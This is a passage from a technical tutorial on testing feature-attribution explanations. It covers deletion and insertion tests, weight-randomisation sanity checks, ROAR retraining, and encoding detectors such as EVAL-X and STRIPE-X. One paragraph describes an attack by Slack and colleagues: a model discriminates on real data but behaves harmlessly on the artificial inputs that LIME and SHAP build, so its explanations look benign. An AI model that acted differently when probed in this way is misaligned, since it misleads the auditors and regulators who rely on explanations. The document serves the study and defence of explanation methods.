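| without the reference penalty | 0.194 | not tested | 0.069 | not tested | 0.152 |
| without label consistency | 0.225 | not tested | 0.095 | not tested | 0.621 |

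TimeX++ scored best on all five datasets when the classifier was a transformer. With a convolutional network on FreqShapes, integrated gradients scored 0.991 and TimeX++ 0.913, so the ranking depends on the model being explained.

Removing the reference penalty makes the explanations much worse on every dataset. This fits the loophole, since a generator whose output is unconstrained can get the right label without a good mask.

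On the heart recordings, removing the label consistency term lowers the score only from 0.660 to 0.621, still well above TimeX, even though none of the remaining terms refers to the classifier's prediction. Most of the agreement with the marked regions must therefore come from the shape of the signal, so a high score on this set is weak evidence that the method found what the classifier uses.

The generated series are closer to real data than series with gaps filled by zeros or averages, by all three statistical measures that Zheng and colleagues applied. They are not consistently closer than series with gaps filled by random values from the data. On SeqComb-UV, the randomly filled series scored much closer to the real data on one measure (0.009 against 0.078, where lower is better). Generating the series therefore reduces the problem of unfamiliar inputs but does not eliminate it.

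For counterfactuals, TimeX++ uses a target of r = 0.1, which favours small masks, and may change only the values inside the mask. This is meant to prevent adversarial noise, tiny changes scattered over the whole input that flip a classifier's answer for no meaningful reason. On heart recordings, TimeX++ changed the answer to the requested class 84.8% of the time while altering about 8% of the values. Two other methods, CoMTE and AB-CF, succeeded every time but altered 100% and 70% of the values. The changes TimeX++ made were larger, with about twice the other methods' average squared difference from the original.

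Zheng and colleagues argue that a successful counterfactual confirms the attribution, because changing the selected values changes the answer. But their algorithm trains for either attribution or counterfactuals, with a different target and generator for each. A flipped answer therefore shows that changing the values in the counterfactual mask can change the prediction, but it does not test the attribution mask shown to the user.

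The bottleneck does not determine how large and smooth a mask should be or what realistic data looks like, so the framework specifies these by hand. Each choice is an assumption about the right explanation and can be wrong. In the counterfactual tests, penalizing irregular masks improved the results on FreqShapes but worsened them on heart recordings, where the informative parts of the signal lie in several separate places.

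## Testing an explanation by removing features

Most tests of an explanation remove some features and record how the model's output changes. A network needs a value for every feature, so the test must replace the removed values, and the choice of replacement can change the result completely.

### What "removed" can mean

Suppose a model reads two neighbouring pixels, each black (0) or white (1), and outputs 1 if they match. Half of all pixels are white, and neighbours match nine times in ten. The table shows how far the output falls on average when we remove the second pixel of a matching pair.

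| What replaces the second pixel | Fall for a white pair | Fall for a black pair |
|---|---|---|
| zero | 1 | 0 |
| the same pixel from a random other image | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| a value drawn to fit the first pixel | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Replacing a pixel with zero makes it black, so a pixel that was already black doesn't change. Replacing it with a value from another image ignores the link between neighbouring pixels, so it shows how strongly the model reacts to the pixel, but it creates far more mismatched pairs than real images contain. Replacing it with a value drawn to fit its neighbour usually restores the original, so the model's score falls only slightly. The relevance term assumes this last kind of replacement.

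Sarpong and Commey note that the last two replacements agree only when the features are independent, and that drawing fitting values requires estimating a distribution with as many dimensions as the input. The noise in IBA resembles the second row because it has the same mean and variance as the usual values. However, it follows a bell curve, so it would turn these pixels into greys that never occur. Text methods often replace a word with a special token. A model that never saw this token in the middle of a sentence has not learned how to respond to it there.

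### Randomising the weights

Before removing features, a practitioner can check whether the explanation depends on the model at all. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's learned weights with random ones and recomputed the explanation. They randomised all the weights at once, cumulatively layer by layer, and one layer at a time with the others left intact. For a model that computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient explanation is the pair of weights, so it must change when they do. They also trained a network on shuffled labels and compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

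*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM among the methods that do not depend on the model's weights. Schulz and colleagues found that IBA's heatmaps did change in a similar test.

A method can also fail this check for reasons unrelated to the weights. If two features score 2 and −1 with the trained weights and −2 and 1 with random ones, their absolute values are the same. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) describes earlier work in which integrated gradients failed on absolute scores but passed once the signs were kept. The result also depends on the task. If an image shows a single object, even a random network's heatmap may highlight it. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, and even guided backpropagation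 passed.

Passing the randomisation check is also weak evidence. For example, the check does not detect encoding, because a selector trained on the randomised model learns a new code for that model's outputs, so its explanations change as the check requires.

### Deleting features in order

A deletion test removes the highest-scored features first, which should make the model's confidence fall quickly. An insertion test adds them first to a blank or blurred input, which should make confidence rise quickly. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) defines two related scores for the top k features. Sensitivity is the fall in confidence after removing those features, and sufficiency is the fall after keeping only those features. A good explanation has high sensitivity and low sufficiency.

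We can also delete the lowest-scored features first, and confidence should then stay high. Attribution methods often rank differently under the two orders, according to *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025). The nine-word review from the beginning, "Slow first hour, but a superb and wonderful ending", shows one way this can happen. Suppose the classifier is 95% confident if it sees either "superb" or "wonderful" and 50% confident otherwise. One explanation ranks these two words at the top, and another ranks "superb" first and "wonderful" last.

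If we delete the highest-scored words first, confidence drops after two deletions with the first ranking but only after nine with the second. If we delete the lowest-scored words first, "superb" remains until the last step with both rankings, so their results are identical. Deleting from the top shows when an explanation misses duplicate evidence, while deleting from the bottom only tests whether the top features are enough.

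In either order, the test cannot show whether confidence fell because evidence disappeared or because the input looked strange. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack that exploits such inputs. Slack and colleagues trained a model to discriminate on real data but give harmless outputs on the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP create, so its explanations look harmless. Deletion tests use the same kind of artificial input. Repeating the test with another replacement value and comparing it with random rankings can reveal some of these problems but not all.

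### Post-hoc accuracy

Post-hoc accuracy catches a pure code, because it runs the original model, which never trained with the selector.

The main problem is that the original model never trained on inputs with most features missing, so its answer for ten words surrounded by blanks may reflect how it treats blanks. Suppose a fraud detector labels 90% of transactions legitimate and also gives that label to an empty record. An explanation with no features then has a post-hoc accuracy of 90%. The score should be compared with the score for the same number of randomly chosen features.

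Post-hoc accuracy also ignores confidence. If the model is 99% sure of a label from the full input and 51% sure from the selected features, the predictions still count as a match. Comparing the two output distributions, for example with KL divergence, would show the difference.

Selected features can also reproduce a prediction without being the reason for it, as AIM's ten-word selections for both verdicts showed.

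### Retraining on what is left

Hooker and colleagues argued in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) that, without retraining, nobody can separate the loss of information from the effect of strange inputs. Their test, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), has four steps:

1. Score the features of every training and test input with the attribution method.
2. Replace the highest-scored share of features in each input with a fixed value.
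3. Train a new network of the same design on the altered data, and repeat this five times.
4. Compare its accuracy with that of networks trained after removing the same share at random.

Raising the share of removed features from 10% to 90% in steps of 10 points takes 45 training runs for each attribution method. A variant called KAR keeps the highest-scored features and removes the rest.

If accuracy falls further than with random removal, the removed features held information that the remaining ones lack. If accuracy doesn't fall, either the features were useless or other features hold the same information. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity, and *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021) addresses it for text by recomputing the scores after each round of masking and retraining. For example, once "superb" is masked in every review, the retrained network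 has to rely on "wonderful", which then gets a high score, so the next round masks it.

Retraining also lets the new network learn from the mask. If an explanation marks the strokes of a handwritten digit, removing them leaves a hole in the shape of the digit. Accuracy then stays high, so the explanation looks bad even though it is correct. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes a remedy by Rong and colleagues called ROAD, which fills each hole with a noisy blend of the surrounding pixels so that the new network can't detect where the hole was. In KAR the error goes the other way, because the positions of the kept features can reveal the label, making a selection that merely encodes the label look like a good explanation.

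ROAR tests a new network, so it measures which features are informative about the labels in the data, and these may differ from the features the original network relies on.

FRESH is a related test. In the form that Puli and colleagues analyse, it cuts out the selected features instead of masking them and trains a new model on what remains, so that model cannot learn from the position of a mask.

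### Which scores detect encoding

Let E_S be 1 if the selector chose exactly the subset S and 0 otherwise. Puli and colleagues define an explanation as encoding if, for selections that occur with positive probability, Y and E_S are still dependent given the values x_S.

A selector provably encodes information about the output in its choice of features when two conditions hold. The displayed values must leave it uncertain whether the selector would choose those features, and knowing that it chose them must change the probabilities of the output. A selector that picks between two features according to irrelevant noise does not encode, because its choice is unpredictable but carries no information about the output.

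They then set two standards for a scoring method. A weak detector never gives its best score to an explanation that encodes. A strong detector gives every non-encoding explanation a higher score than every encoding one.

Their counterexample is a noisy version of the switch. The inputs a, b and c are fair bits. The output copies a if c is 1 and b if c is 0, except that one time in ten it takes the opposite value. The encoding explanation shows the input that c selects and hides c.

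ROAR removes the displayed bit, leaving c and the bit that the output did not copy. These don't help predict the output, so the new network can only guess, which gives the encoding explanation the best possible ROAR score. FRESH leaves even less information and gives the same result, so neither test is even a weak detector.

EVAL-X, whose predictor learns from randomly masked inputs, is a weak detector when it scores log-probabilities. An explanation falls short of the best possible score by the average KL divergence of P(Y|x) from P(Y|x_S). If that divergence is zero, the displayed values x_S already provide all the information about Y in the whole input, so the selector's choice of features can't add any.

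The same example shows that it is not a strong detector. Someone who sees only a assigns a probability of 0.7 to the output that matches it. The encoding explanation displays a bit that matches the output nine times in ten, so its average score is 0.9 ln 0.7 + 0.1 ln 0.3 = −0.44 nats. An explanation that always displays c doesn't encode, but it scores only ln 0.5 = −0.69 nats. If only one feature is allowed, no explanation scores higher than the encoding one.

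### STRIPE-X

Puli and colleagues repair EVAL-X by subtracting a penalty for the information in the choice:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α E[ I(E_S; Y | x_S) ]

The mutual information here is the information that the selector's choice adds for someone who already sees the values, and α sets the weight of the penalty. In the noisy switch, this mutual information is 0.102 nats. With α = 20, the value used in all the paper's experiments, the penalty lowers the encoding explanation's score from −0.44 to −2.48.

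An explanation that doesn't encode has no penalty, and its EVAL-X score is never below −H(Y), the score for guessing from the overall frequencies of the outputs. If an explanation does encode, a large enough α always pushes its score below −H(Y). In the noisy switch, any α above 2.5 is enough. A score below −H(Y) is therefore a sign of encoding, even without another explanation to compare it with.

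They tested this on the four-patch images from their REAL-X experiment, where a colour determines which animal photograph counts. Higher scores are better, and guessing gives −0.69 on EVAL-X.

| What the explanation shows | Encodes | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the colour and the photograph that counts | no | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| always the bottom photograph | no | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
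| the photograph that counts, without the colour | yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 |
| the patch that best reproduces the full prediction | yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −1.30 |
| the upper or lower colour patch, depending on the label | yes | 0.51 | −0.69 | −5.95 |

STRIPE-X ranks all five correctly. But a network has to estimate its penalty by predicting which features the selector chose, once with the label and once without it. If dogs and cats are equally common, an explanation that shows the photograph that counts but not the colour should have a penalty term of 0.216 nats before multiplying by α. The published scores imply an estimate of only 0.023. The explanation's score still fell below −0.69, but the method could miss weaker encoding. Overestimates matter too, because with α = 20 an overestimate of 0.01 nats lowers the score by 0.2.

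### Explanations written by a language model

Puli and colleagues also used STRIPE-X on the Llama 3 explanations mentioned earlier, which usually left out the review's closing sentence. For "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow", Llama 3 listed only "hollow" when the review ended with "that is it", and only "resplendent" when it ended with a request to reverse the adjectives.

The evaluation covered the 8,136 of 10,000 reviews that had one of the five most common selections. The EVAL-X score was −0.497 and the estimated penalty term was 0.114, so STRIPE-X was −2.78, far below −0.69. The prompt told the model to include all the words it looked at but also asked for as few words as possible, and the model may have followed one instruction at the expense of the other. The experiment covers one model, one prompt and artificial reviews, so it doesn't show how often real explanations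 encode.

### Mutual information as a score

Researchers can also use mutual information to score an explanation instead of producing one. Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, gave language models a question and a passage that contradicted the model's answer from memory. The model's new answer showed whether it had relied on the passage or its memory. In other tests, they gave the model two passages with different answers.

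A highlight explanation scores every word of the passage. Sun and colleagues took the five highest scores, X, and measured how much they reveal about the source of the answer, Y:

I(Y; X) / H(Y)

A value of 0.2 means that the scores remove 20% of the uncertainty about the source. To estimate it, they found the five nearest neighbours of each example by Euclidean distance between the score vectors. They used the share of neighbours with each label as the probability of that label, and averaged the entropy of these shares to get H(Y|X). This method assumes that examples with similar scores have similar sources, and that five neighbours are enough to estimate a probability.

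Five neighbours are too few, because the formula gives a reduction in uncertainty even when the scores are pure noise. If both labels are equally common, the average entropy of the shares is then 0.83 bits instead of 1, a reduction of 17%. With a single passage, the reported reduction was 19.8% for deleting one word at a time, 16.5% for MechLight, the paper's own method, and about 9% for integrated gradients and attention weights. The 9% is lower than the formula should give even for noise, so the calculation may have differed from the published description. Repeating the test with shuffled labels would show how much each reduction exceeds the one produced by noise.

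They acknowledge that the estimate is prone to overfitting and add a second score. A small classifier predicts the labels in batches and trains on each batch only after predicting it. The score is the classifier's average code length per label, so memorising earlier examples does not help. Both scores showed similar trends, which supports the comparison between methods more than it supports the percentages.

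Neither score takes into account which words the explanation highlights. A method would get a perfect result if it gave an arbitrary word a high score whenever the answer came from the passage and a low score otherwise. MechLight could benefit from a similar effect because it shows the attention of the one component that most favours the model's answer over the rival answer. It therefore already uses the information that the test is meant to recover from the scores.

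The test of exact location avoids this problem because it checks how highly each method ranks the answer word in the passage. The score is the reciprocal of that rank, so first place scores 1 and third place 0.33. With a single contradicting passage, the median score was 0.345 for MechLight and 0.310 for integrated gradients. All methods did worse on long passages.

### A procedure

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting attributions. Applied to the methods covered here, it calls for these settings:

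- the model and the exact output, including whether the explanation is for the predicted class, the true label or all class probabilities
- the unit that counts as a feature, and any smoothing or loss of signs in the heatmap
- what replaces a removed feature, and the layer if the noise goes inside the network
- the number of features k, the price per feature γ or the price per bit β, and how the user chose it
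- the number of random samples, the seeds and the spread between runs

The checks can then run in order of increasing effort. The last is a test by Bastings and colleagues that Sarpong and Commey recommend for debugging text classifiers.

| Check | Reject the explanation if |
|---|---|
| Randomise the weights and compare signed scores | it hardly changes, even on inputs where only one of several objects sets the label |
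| Delete features from the top and from the bottom, with two different replacements | it does no better than a random ranking with either replacement |
| Run the original model on the selected features alone | the model repeats its prediction no more often than with equally many random features |
| Compute STRIPE-X, with the model's own outputs as Y | the score is clearly below −H(Y), beyond the estimation error |
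| Plant a word that predicts the label in the training data, and confirm that the model uses it | the word is not near the top of the ranking |

The planted-word test requires training a new model, so it evaluates the attribution method and not an explanation of a model already in use. ROAR is worth the retraining mainly for finding out which features of the data are informative. If an explanation passes a deletion test with one replacement and fails with the other, the result is inconclusive, and the explanation should not be used to support a claim about what the model relies on.
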